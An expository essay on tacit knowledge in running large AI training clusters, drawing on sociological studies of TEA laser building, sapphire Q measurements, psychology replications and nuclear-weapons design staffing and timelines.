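# Tacit knowledge in large-scale AI training infrastructure: what studies of laser building and nuclear-weapons design suggest

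## What tacit knowledge is, and what training-infrastructure engineers do

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through personal contact but that nobody has put, or can put, into words, diagrams or formulas. Sociologists of science have studied it in laser building and nuclear-weapons design. It is also relevant to the engineers who run the clusters on which companies train large AI models. A cluster connects thousands of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning, mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) through fast networks and uses them as one machine. A training run, one continuous effort to train a model, can occupy a cluster for weeks or months. Parts of the cluster fail throughout, and engineers have written down only part of what they know about keeping the run going.

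### A slow run on healthy machines

Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, describe a typical fault from Amazon's clusters. Each GPU in a machine has its own network adapter, the card that connects it to the other machines. When one adapter dies, the communication library (the software that moves data between GPUs) reroutes that GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter. Nothing crashes and no hardware alert fires. The machine also passes the standard communication test, which only checks that data arrives. But the second adapter now carries double traffic, which slows training. Each training step took 8.7 seconds before the repair and 8.4 seconds after it.

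An experienced engineer looking at this run might suspect a bad link on one machine. A good part of that suspicion could have come from a runbook, a set of written steps for handling a known kind of fault. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, a public guide from Imbue, an AI company that trained on 4,088 GPUs, has a section close to a runbook that matches patterns of slowdown to their likely causes. A run that starts at less than a tenth of its expected speed and stays there most often has a hardware fault in the network, such as a dead switch. A run that settles at 60 to 80 percent of its expected speed most commonly has a degraded link, especially one like the Amazon fault, where a single GPU's adapter is faulty and its traffic goes through another.

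Amazon's run lost only 3 to 4 percent of its speed, and Imbue's list has no entry for a small, steady loss. The nearest entry, for a run that fluctuates between 90 and 100 percent, points to links higher up in the network, so an engineer who followed it literally would start in the wrong place. The engineer has to recognize the listed fault at about a tenth of its listed size. Before that, someone has to sense that 8.7 seconds a step is slow for this model on this cluster, when perhaps nobody has yet seen it take 8.4. The engineer then has to decide which machines to test first and whether saving 0.3 seconds a step is worth interrupting the run. A better runbook might cover some of this, but it is not obvious how much.

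### How a run is spread over a cluster

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. The parameters are the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the model. In each step, the model processes a batch of data, and the system computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's error. The system then applies these changes and begins the next step.

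A large model does not fit on one GPU, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different shares of the data. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different GPUs, which pass their results from one to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the big matrices inside a layer across GPUs. All three require GPUs to exchange data. On the 504-GPU cluster described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the eight GPUs inside each machine exchange pieces of matrix computation over a short, very fast connection. The machines pool their gradients over a second network, and a third carries training data and saved copies of the model.

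The pooling of gradients shows why everyone depends on everyone. *SPARe* (2026) gives it as a formula. If N groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model, and group i computes a partial gradient gᵢ from its own share of the data, the update uses the average:

ḡ = (1/N) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

The average needs a term from every group, so the step cannot finish if one group drops out. If one is late, the others wait, so a step lasts as long as its slowest participant. Engineers call a slow machine that holds back the rest a straggler. In *ARGUS*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a job on about 4,000 GPUs at the Chinese company Tencent in which four slow GPUs pushed the time per step from about 4 seconds to more than 200.

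Some faulty chips compute incorrect numbers without any error signal, a problem known as silent data corruption. Averaging mixes the wrong number into the update that every copy of the model receives, and the error does not show up in the timings. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for this fault with training on healthy ones. Most of the disturbances to individual gradients were small, but models could still end up with different weights, and in some cases the loss (the measure of the model's error) spiked. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found, in experiments on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, that recomputing the latest step limits the damage if the corruption is detected in time.

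Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and the rest of the training state, protect against outright failure. In ordinary synchronized training, when one GPU fails, the whole job goes back to the last checkpoint. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta sees a failure about every 18 minutes at that scale. A restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent of the time. They propose restarting only the copy of the model that contains the failed part while the other copies keep training, which raises the share to 80 percent.

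### What the engineers do

The work starts before training, with bring-up, which means getting new machines and their network to function. About a tenth of Imbue's machines failed to boot, mostly for physical reasons such as miswired cables and broken power supplies. In around a quarter of the machines, internal cables needed reseating, presumably because people had jostled them while servicing the GPUs. The network's management software could not find the switches because, according to the wiring list, the top level was designed as eight separate networks with no path between them.

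Engineers then tune the system. Liu and colleagues found that tuning a machine's CPUs, which load data and coordinate communication, could speed up training by as much as 15 percent without changing the GPUs. The right number of CPU cores depends on the kind of model, and setting the CPU frequency too high makes the system unstable, so engineers can't simply copy the settings from the last run.

Engineers watch a training run while it is going. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes, describes how the team behind OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, spent large parts of the day looking at curves and system readings. They paused unstable runs, lowered the learning rate (the size of each update) when the loss looked risky, and replaced bad machines. The notes recommend having a written response for each alert, and give the example of an alert for steps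 that slow by more than 20 percent, which would not have detected the dead adapter at Amazon.

Diagnosis is the hardest part to learn from the outside, because readings can mean the opposite of what they seem to mean. In a slow run, the GPU that spends the least time communicating is usually the culprit. It reaches each exchange last, when all the others are ready, so it finishes quickly, while the healthy GPUs log long communication times that are mostly waiting. Zhou and colleagues describe a job on about 10,000 GPUs whose step time rose from 30 seconds to over 90. A monitoring system reported a network port down on one of the affected machines, and the operations staff scheduled a network repair. But the slow operations were pure computation and didn't use the network, and replacing the machines fixed the run at once.

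Missing log messages can also help engineers diagnose a problem. When a run hung at Imbue, the engineers often had to work out which machines had not written a certain message.

Finally, someone decides whether to stop the job. Liu and colleagues give a written policy. If a suspect machine has no visible effect on speed, operators leave the job running and monitor the machine. If the slowdown is moderate and sustained, around 10 percent, they wait for the next checkpoint. If it is 20 percent or more, they restart immediately without the machine. The 3 to 4 percent loss in the paper's own example falls between the first two cases. At Lablup, operators left machines out of a job for a mixture of reasons: confirmed faults, observed slowness and precaution. That cluster had no instrument for measuring the speed of individual steps, so operators spotted slow machines only by noticing that some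 sessions ran slower than others.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea that people rely on knowledge they cannot state comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. The introductory essay *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his best-known statement of it, from his book *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". His stock example, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, was that people recognize a familiar face without being able to explain how. Delaney (1998), in *Knowledge, tacit*, summarizes Polanyi's view that treating science as a body of fully explicit statements cannot account for discovery, because all knowledge has a personal side that no analysis removes.

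Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge put into words, symbols or code, which people can store and copy without involving the person who has it. Imbue's list of slowdowns is explicit knowledge, and so is the rule about short communication times, now that Salpekar and colleagues have published it.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. The definition deliberately includes both what nobody could write down and what people have merely failed to write down. From a study of physicists who struggled to repeat a measurement on sapphire crystals, Collins drew up five kinds of knowledge that a laboratory visit can pass on. A is the person who has the skill, and B is the visitor.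 The cluster examples in the right-hand column are illustrations, not reported cases.

| Kind | Collins's account | Illustration from a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | A keeps the tricks of the trade back, or a journal has no room for them. | A company publishes its model's design but leaves out the network settings that stopped its runs from hanging. |
| Mismatched salience | A and B attend to different variables, so A does not know what B needs to hear and B does not know what to ask. | A storage team and a network team discuss the same stall, and each leaves out the one reading the other needs. |
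| Ostensive | Pointing, showing or feeling conveys what words and pictures cannot. | A veteran points at a live graph and tells a newcomer that this jitter is harmless and that one is a failing link. |
| Unrecognized | A does something that matters without realizing it, and B picks up the habit. | An engineer always restarts machines in small groups, and neither the engineer nor the trainee knows that a mass restart would overwhelm the network's control software. |
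| Uncognized | People do it without knowing how, as they form sentences in their native language, and others acquire it only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. | After years on call, an engineer senses from a screen of readings that a run is about to fail and cannot name the reading that gave it away. |

The kinds overlap in practice. For example, Collins assigned the knack of greasing a thread to three of them. Philosophers also disagree about the uncognized kind. Some expect science to explain every such ability eventually, which would make it only unrecognized for now, while others hold that abilities like language are irreducibly social. Collins leaves the question open, and later classifications divide tacit knowledge differently.

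Unlike the other kinds, concealed knowledge doesn't fit Polanyi's remark, because the person who has it could explain it but doesn't. Collins finds it philosophically dull. It may still be a large share of the tacit knowledge about training clusters, because companies compete and published papers leave out the messy parts of the work. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long public guide to training language models, says that research reports show only what worked and omit the late-night debugging and the bugs that spoil a run unnoticed. So a skill's absence from the documents is weak evidence that it can't be written down.

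### Four routes to routine

Esoteric procedures do become ordinary, and Collins distinguishes four ways in which this happens.

When people meet and compare what they know, things that were not obvious become obvious. In this way they can share concealed, mismatched and ostensive knowledge. On Lablup's cluster, for example, five organizations used the same monitoring data to diagnose a storage bottleneck together. The bottleneck appeared when about 60 machines ran at once, but not in tests on two to four. Lablup judges that no single team could have isolated it.

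A second route is scientific understanding, which turns unrecognized knowledge into something people can state and share in writing. Imbue's training runs used to slow down over time and recover after any restart. An engineer could have learned to restart a slow run without knowing why it helped. The team guessed that automatic garbage collection, which frees unused memory, was running at different times on different machines, so that each pause held up all of them. Profiling confirmed the guess. The team then scheduled garbage collection for the same moment on every machine, and the slowdown disappeared.

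A skill can also spread through contact while staying tacit, so that more people have it but still nobody can explain it. Engineering papers are a poor source of evidence for this, because a skill that nobody can explain is hard to write down. Hugging Face calls model training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says teams improve as they train more models, which fits the idea but doesn't show how the skill passes between people.

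The remaining route is packaging, in which someone builds the skill into a tool so that its users no longer need it. The engineering literature has plenty of evidence on this. Salpekar and colleagues built the rule about short communication times into a program that collects data from every GPU and completes an analysis in under five seconds. To test how well it handles hangs, they injected about 1,500 failures into jobs of several hundred GPUs, and it identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a month before and a month after Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, introduced a similar tool. Beforehand, finding the source of a slowdown depended on customer complaints and "human intuition" and took 74 hours on average. Afterwards it took about two minutes. The 74-hour average rests on four cases, all of whose causes remained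 unknown, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but its direction is hard to doubt.

Tools that package engineers' knowledge tend to leave some of it out. In one job at Tencent, also on about 4,000 GPUs, training ran slower than expected, but none of the three automatic levels of Zhou and colleagues' tool raised an alert. Engineers went through the readings by hand and noticed one GPU that took 173 milliseconds over a computation that its peers did in about 92. Removing the machine restored the speed. The tool had missed the GPU because the model was learning from images of many shapes, which can make normal times vary two- or threefold, so the GPU's time was not a statistical outlier. Zhou and colleagues could explain this afterwards, and a later version of the tool might catch such a case. They also write that getting from an alert to a confirmed cause still depends on engineers'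 expertise.

### Three questions

Discussions of tacit knowledge in AI development often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Codification means turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, for example by writing it down. Knowledge of the garbage-collection fault can clearly be written down. The sense that 8.7 seconds is too slow might also be codified with enough records of past runs, or the written version might always lag behind the newest cluster.

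Whether an AI system can learn tacit knowledge by any means is a separate question from whether that knowledge can be written down. Nobody has written out how people recognize a face, Polanyi's own example, yet software does it after training on examples. An AI system might learn to diagnose clusters without a manual, from logs, from practice on deliberately broken systems, or from watching engineers at work. A system could also have the whole runbook and still fail to recognize a fault that appears at a tenth of its listed size.

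If engineers learn this skill by apprenticeship, doing real work beside someone who already has it, that does not show they could learn it no other way. They may learn from colleagues because the skill cannot be passed on otherwise, but also because asking is quicker than reading, because the documentation is out of date, or because the employer would rather not have the tricks on paper. An organization that lost its experienced people, or a rival that obtained all its documents, would be truly stuck only if the skill could not be passed on any other way.

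## Field studies of laboratories copying an instrument

Much of the evidence that technical skill passes through personal contact comes from studies of physicists who tried to copy one another's equipment. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed a new kind of laser from the Canadian laboratory that invented it to the British laboratories that wanted one, and asked how the people at each one had learned to build it.

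### The spread of the TEA laser

A gas laser can produce more power at higher gas pressure, but the electric current then tends to arc through the gas instead of energizing it evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. It also sent the current across the line of the beam, which kept the voltage manageable. This design is called a TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". Origin first ran one early in 1968, but official secrecy delayed the announcement until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

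In the summer of 1971 Collins looked for British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and found seven by asking each one for the names of others. One was a government defence laboratory, called Grimbledon in the study, another was a civil or other government laboratory, and five were university departments. Collins also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, which turned up three laboratories, checked grant applications, which turned up four, and searched for papers that cited the original ones, which turned up one. All were already on the list. Collins interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

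Getting the laser to work was an unusually clear test of whether a laboratory had acquired the skill to build it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. There was no such clear test for the gravitational-wave detectors he studied next, because physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories. Of the twelve transfers on Collins's map, four involved someone working at the source laboratory for a long period, for example as a visiting fellow or a student on placement. One visit was often not enough. People went home, built a laser that failed, and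 visited again or telephoned.

The laboratories also learned mostly from people they already had a connection with. Six of the twelve transfers followed earlier exchanges of information about other equipment, and five followed a direct or indirect acquaintance. In one of those five, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone at the source laboratory. Only one transfer began with just a letter, and that relationship was shaky until the laboratory seeking help started sending students.

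Every laboratory that passed the skill on had built a working laser itself. Twice, people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. This is in some ways more interesting than the failure of the journal articles, because a well-informed go-between can answer questions and talk for as long as the listener likes. If the only problem had been that the articles were too short, the go-betweens should have been some help. But the evidence is two recollections in a footnote, with no account of what the particulars were or what went wrong.

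### The transformer, the lead and the banister rail

Another laboratory had built a working laser, and its builders considered the transformer an ordinary component. A scientist from Origin looked at the laser and realized from previous experience that its success depended on the transformer's inductance. Inductance is a circuit's resistance to sudden changes in current, so it affects how quickly a pulse can build up, and this kind of laser depends on very short pulses. People in the field considered the transformer's inductance insignificant at the time, so the builders could not have warned a visitor about it, however willing they were to help. A visitor could have examined the whole laser, gone home, used a different transformer and built a laser that didn't work.

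Collins gave Physics Today a similar example about the lead between the top electrode and a large capacitor, which stores the charge for the pulse. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected, but not how far apart they are. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the lead too long and its inductance too high for the laser to fire. Someone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser would build the complicated metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor up close to the electrode. They could do this without knowing what the frame was for.

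Laboratories could also overestimate how precise a part had to be. One version of the laser used electrodes with a special curve, called a Rogowski profile. The source laboratory supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that it had to be machined very accurately. One laboratory tried to meet that standard and couldn't. Another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that talking to one another could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as a whole set of equipment might cost.

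These facts are all easy to write down: the transformer needs checking, the lead must be short, and the exact curve doesn't matter. So they are weak evidence for knowledge that words can't express. They are better evidence that experts can't list in advance everything that matters, and can be wrong about what does. Someone writing a runbook for a training cluster has the same difficulty. They won't think to mention a setting that has never caused trouble, and may well include a precaution that never mattered.

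Scientists could not always explain why a laser failed. One British group built what was, as far as they could see, an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but it didn't work and they gave up. A scientist said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because these worked perhaps one day in five. One of the developers had four mutually contradictory theories of how the laser worked, so it is hard to see who could have written a good manual at that stage.

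### Rivals and partial answers

The laboratories also kept things from each other, though nobody reported an outright refusal of a visit. Hosts sometimes showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which one scientist described as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Nearly everyone told Collins at first that they were open to anybody, and he got people to admit to the tactic only by asking detailed technical questions.

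The tactic works because the visitor doesn't know what to ask. The visitor leaves with true but incomplete information and builds a laser that doesn't work. An honest failure to communicate has the same result, so the visitor can't tell whether the host was holding something back or had never thought of it. A sociologist interviewing them both a year later may not be able to tell either.

Rivalry limited how much the laboratories helped each other. Grimbledon helped the universities, and Collins attributes this to its being so far ahead that it had little to fear from them. The other six laboratories hardly helped each other. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among them, the two laboratories did not know of each other's work on TEA lasers. Even after Collins told them, they made no new contacts. Later he deliberately passed on news of one laboratory's useful progress to another, which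 didn't follow it up. Some small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster.

Helping people was also a lot of work. Grimbledon became less accessible as enquiries increased. One of the laser's inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that demands for talks and conference appearances had stopped the development programme for a full year. So some of the withholding may have been due to lack of time.

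Collins doesn't estimate how much of the difficulty came from concealment and how much from knowledge that nobody could have volunteered, and the interviews probably couldn't show this. Origin comes closest to a case without concealment. It published details, received visitors from all over the world and sold rights to manufacturers, who got continuing consultancy as well as engineers' drawings. The consultancy suggests that the drawings weren't enough, though companies pay for technical support for many reasons.

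### Twenty years without a repetition

Collins's later study of sapphire follows a single transfer much more closely. The quality factor, or Q, of a material describes how slowly it stops ringing after someone sets it vibrating. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, with a starting amplitude A₀, its amplitude after t seconds is

A(t) = A₀ · e^(−πft/Q)

A team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature for about 20 years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, a crystal with Moscow's best Q takes 53 minutes for its amplitude to fall to about a third of its starting value, while one with the best Western Q takes less than 7 minutes. The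 measurements mattered because physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of the next gravitational-wave detectors.

To measure Q, experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an electric field, switch the field off and watch the vibration die away. Energy leaks out through the thread, its clamp and the remaining air. Very little can raise the reading by accident, but any leak lowers it, so a low reading can mean a poor crystal or poor technique. Western physicists couldn't rule out that Moscow had special crystals, because the early work was connected with cruise-missile guidance, and the Russians apparently did nothing to clear this up.

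A slow training run raises a similar question. Many things can slow a cluster, but few can make it look faster than it is. A team that falls short of the speed another company reports has to decide whether the fault lies in its machines or in how it runs them. How long it keeps looking for the fault will depend on whether it believes the other company's figure.

In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks testing it with 20 different suspensions without getting a reading above about 20 million. They wrote to Checkhov about this and were told that, according to the Moscow notebooks, the piece wasn't as good as he had said.

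By January 1999 the Glasgow group had never seen a high reading, even in Moscow, but they weren't suspicious, as an outsider might have been. Their leader, whom Collins calls Donald, explained that Checkhov would predict that one change would improve the result and another would make it worse, and he was right each time. The group had also seen how carefully the Russians worked. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, treat the ability to judge another scientist's skill and trustworthiness as itself a kind of tacit knowledge, which people get from belonging to a community.

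Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in just over a week. In mid-June they made the first measurement in the West of a Q over 100 million. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, which is good evidence that the high Q did not depend on using Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

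### What Glasgow learned from the visitor

Donald thought the main lesson was patience. The Glasgow group used to accept a result once several runs agreed. Checkhov would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result.

Checkhov also made each run quicker. Glasgow had pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every measurement. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum, which was good enough for most of what they needed to learn. Checkhov hung the crystal on a very short thread, so the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The thread was fine Chinese silk greased with lard, whereas Glasgow had used steel piano wire and a laboratory grease.

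Some of this was already in print. The Moscow physicists had written, in a book that appeared in English in 1985, that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic and assume that the thread's length didn't matter. People who built the laser from a circuit diagram made much the same assumption about the length of the capacitor's lead, though their diagram didn't show that length.

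The right amount of grease was harder to describe in writing. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band that a greased thread left on the crystal, and after a slightly disappointing run he told Collins that there probably hadn't been quite enough. Judging the grease comes much closer than the banister rail to something people can show but not put into words, although a set of photographs, each labelled with its Q, might have conveyed part of it.

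Patience, which mattered most to Donald, is easier to write about. Collins proposes that scientists report how hard a result was to get by stating how many months and runs the first success took, and how many runs a new sample takes now. A group that knew to expect 100 failures would not give up after 20. A guide to training runs could likewise report the number of restarts or failed configurations.

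The sapphire study covers one group and mostly one visitor. The first success came after a year of practice, during a week of very long days, with a new crystal and with Checkhov in the room. It is unclear which of these made the difference, and Checkhov brought materials as well as skill. Collins also mentions that an Australian group reported an independent repetition in July 1999, using a tungsten wire. If the repetition was independent, contact with Moscow was not the only way to learn the measurement.

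### Whether the papers were good enough to test

Nobody could build a TEA laser from the literature, but much of it was poor. Collins wrote in 1974 that the early articles, at least, served little purpose beyond claiming priority. Some scientists thought the articles would have been more misleading than helpful. A member of Origin said that an article always includes enough to prove its authors did the work, but never enough for others to repeat it. If authors left details out on purpose, a reader's failure to build the laser is weak evidence of what they could have written down.

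Collins's later accounts are tidier than the 1974 paper. He told Physics Today that the journals had contained "very good information" on how to build the laser. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins 2018), an interview about the early days of science studies, he said that everyone with a working laser had spent time with others who had one. The 1974 paper also counted telephone calls as contact. It is probably the better guide, since it is closer to the events and less convenient for the argument. Collins also told Fetz that he had thought of learning as something like picking up a language before he began the fieldwork, and that he added the term "tacit knowledge" to the paper only after a referee suggested it.

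A footnote in the 1974 paper describes a much better test. An unusually detailed article had just appeared in the *Review of Scientific Instruments*, with scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, instructions for making a tool to do the difficult machining, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. Its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium, and to pay someone else to machine them.

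Collins published before the outcome was known. The telephone call can be used to argue either that written instructions are enough or that they are not. The readers had excellent instructions and still wanted to speak to someone who had done the work. But they asked about tolerances, which had also misled another laboratory, and another paragraph in the article might have answered them. A telephone call also involves far less contact than an apprenticeship. Collins wrote only that nobody in the network had yet succeeded from documents alone, and did not claim that it was impossible.

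Gourlay, in *‘Tacit knowledge’*, a review of how researchers use the term, objects that Collins applies it too widely. The Russians presumably knew that they did their trial runs at a poorer vacuum and didn't report it. The first laser builders, by contrast, had no idea that the length of the lead mattered, and Gourlay thinks calling this tacit knowledge stretches the term too far, because they were just ignorant. The objection is convincing for the lead but less so for Gourlay's other example, the length of the sapphire's thread, because Checkhov seems to have kept the thread short for a reason.

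Knowledge can fail to reach another laboratory for several reasons, which need different remedies. If people are withholding something, they need a reason to share it. If they have just left it out, a longer paper or a good question may be enough. If they don't know it themselves, someone has to discover it, or copy the whole set-up and hope that this includes the important part. Cluster engineers have an advantage in copying because they can duplicate a configuration file exactly, including the settings nobody understands, but they can't do that with cables or the habits of the people on call. Schmidt argues in *The Trouble with 'Tacit Knowledge'* that sorting knowledge into kinds distracts researchers from how people actually teach each other at work, and the laser and sapphire studies are most useful where they describe that teaching.

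### Replication when the authors want to be copied

Psychology is a useful check on the explanation based on secrecy and papers that lack detail, because many psychologists began publishing their materials, data and code so that others could repeat their work after well-known findings failed to hold up in the early 2010s. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 publicly funded Dutch replication projects, mostly in psychology. They interviewed the project leaders and about 20 other researchers, and watched the work in six projects.

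The replicators generally expected to follow a protocol. One, under the pseudonym Susan, described the process as "completely by the book". But they found the instructions vague or ambiguous, and many had to consult the original authors. Celine, another replicator, thought the original paper was good but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. Questions also arose when protocols were written specifically for other people to follow. Anton, who managed a laboratory that took part in multi-site studies, still had to ask the organizers about the protocols they had written for participants.

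So the gaps remain even when authors try to be clear, which counts against secrecy as the whole explanation. But Anton settled his questions in writing or by video call, so he needed someone who knew the answers but didn't need to work beside them. Studies of tacit knowledge don't always distinguish between a document alone and one whose authors answer questions.

Training the people who ran the experiments looked more like apprenticeship. In one project, a research assistant had to be strict and cold to put participants under stress. She learned by practising and by imitating her supervisor, who also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants first. In another, a trainee learning to use an eye-tracking device was advised to practise on a roommate until she had a feeling for it, and was given three people's telephone numbers in case she needed more help.

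Brenninkmeijer and colleagues consider it obvious that tacit skill matters in these laboratories. But they did not compare these trainees with others who had only written instructions, and psychology has no test of whether someone has learned the job that is as clear as a laser making a wall smoke. When a replication finds no effect, the replicators may have made a mistake, or the effect may never have existed. Many teams tried to prevent arguments about which explanation was right by deciding in advance what would count as success. In one project, the researchers debated whether at least 50 or 75 percent of participants had to behave as predicted, and chose 75 partly because they thought reviewers would prefer it.

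One of the replicators, Nadia, picked up part of an experimenter's manner from earlier videos of the experiment, without the experimenter being there. Her study needed someone warm and gentle. She noticed how calm the woman running the experiment was and decided she should be calm too.

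## Interviews and historical records of nuclear-weapons design

A small group can build a TEA laser on a bench, but a training cluster needs specialists in networks, storage, hardware and machine learning. Nuclear-weapons design is more like building a cluster, because thousands of people contribute to one device and full-scale trials are expensive. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded that this work depends on tacit knowledge. They drew on the history of the first weapons laboratory, interviews with designers, and the record of the programmes that followed. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the study almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so the study is mostly about how many people the work took, how long it took them and whom they learned from.

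### A laboratory planned for 38 scientists and assistants

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill had turned out to be as important as nuclear physics in building the first atomic bombs. In 1942, many physicists expected that producing the nuclear material would be hard but turning it into a bomb would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought its job was too simple. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote that "three experienced men" and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn John Manley drew up a plan for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, which Oppenheimer enlarged only slightly. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered around 3,000.

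The numbers show that very good physicists badly misjudged the job, but they are weaker evidence for the role of tacit knowledge. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify nuclear material on the site. Some came from gaps in the physics. In 1944, for example, a measurement forced the laboratory to abandon one of its designs. The physicists may also have lacked knowledge that was already in metallurgy and engineering textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this possibility. They think the historical evidence is against it, but only tentatively, because the historians they relied on hadn't been asking about tacit knowledge.

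A few details do suggest that some skills arrived with particular people. When the physicists had to work in a field that most of them knew less well, their approach was too formal and mathematical. Conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist, reportedly supplied most of the "simple intuitive considerations which give true physical understanding". The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples.

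### What designers said about judgment

By the late 1980s weapons design had become more routine, and some people in the laboratories found it dull. Designers used computer programs with 100,000 to a million lines of code. One might have expected explicit knowledge to be enough by then, if it ever would be.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, including designers and the computing experts who supported them. One interviewee said that the computer programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. Staff adjusted the programs to fit the results of past tests, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured result was within 25 percent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. The designers said they made up for these limits with judgment about what would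 work, which parts of a program to trust and which small differences between weapons would matter.

They also said that judgment took a long time to acquire. A new designer, even one with the right background in physics, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, and another about seventy. New designers learned by working beside senior ones, who also reviewed their results. The reviews could be brutal. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test, and described seeing men in tears.

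Manufacturing depended on judgment too. The plants couldn't afford to discard every part with a nick or a scratch, so they reported the damage to the laboratories and asked whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon. For one production step, staff had tried several instruments, but none could gauge the state of a surface as well as a person looking at it. Similarly, the Glasgow physicist judged the grease on a thread by the mark it left.

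One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed, because it was "too dynamic". MacKenzie and Spinardi offer this as a sign that the knowledge is hard to codify. But "too dynamic" could also mean that the book would have gone out of date faster than one person could write it, a different problem that a bigger team might have solved.

The designers had a reason to overstate the importance of their judgment. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and if designers could acquire judgment only through testing, a ban would eventually destroy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that some of the testimony was part of the campaign against a ban. They reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computing specialists, who had some reason to defend their programs. This answers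 the charge of bias fairly well. But nearly all the interviewees had worked only on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and judgment may matter less for simpler ones.

### Programmes that redid the work

The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected suggest that programmes that had the documents were not much faster than the original one, although they should have been if documents were enough.

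| Programme | What it had from an earlier programme | Start | First successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing to copy | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description from a spy, but nobody who had worked on the American bomb | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and what they remembered | 1947 | 1952 |
| Livermore | Access to Los Alamos's documents and a few experienced people | 1952 | 1955 |
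| France | No known help with design | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Soviet help in other areas, but very little with design | about 1955 | 1964 |

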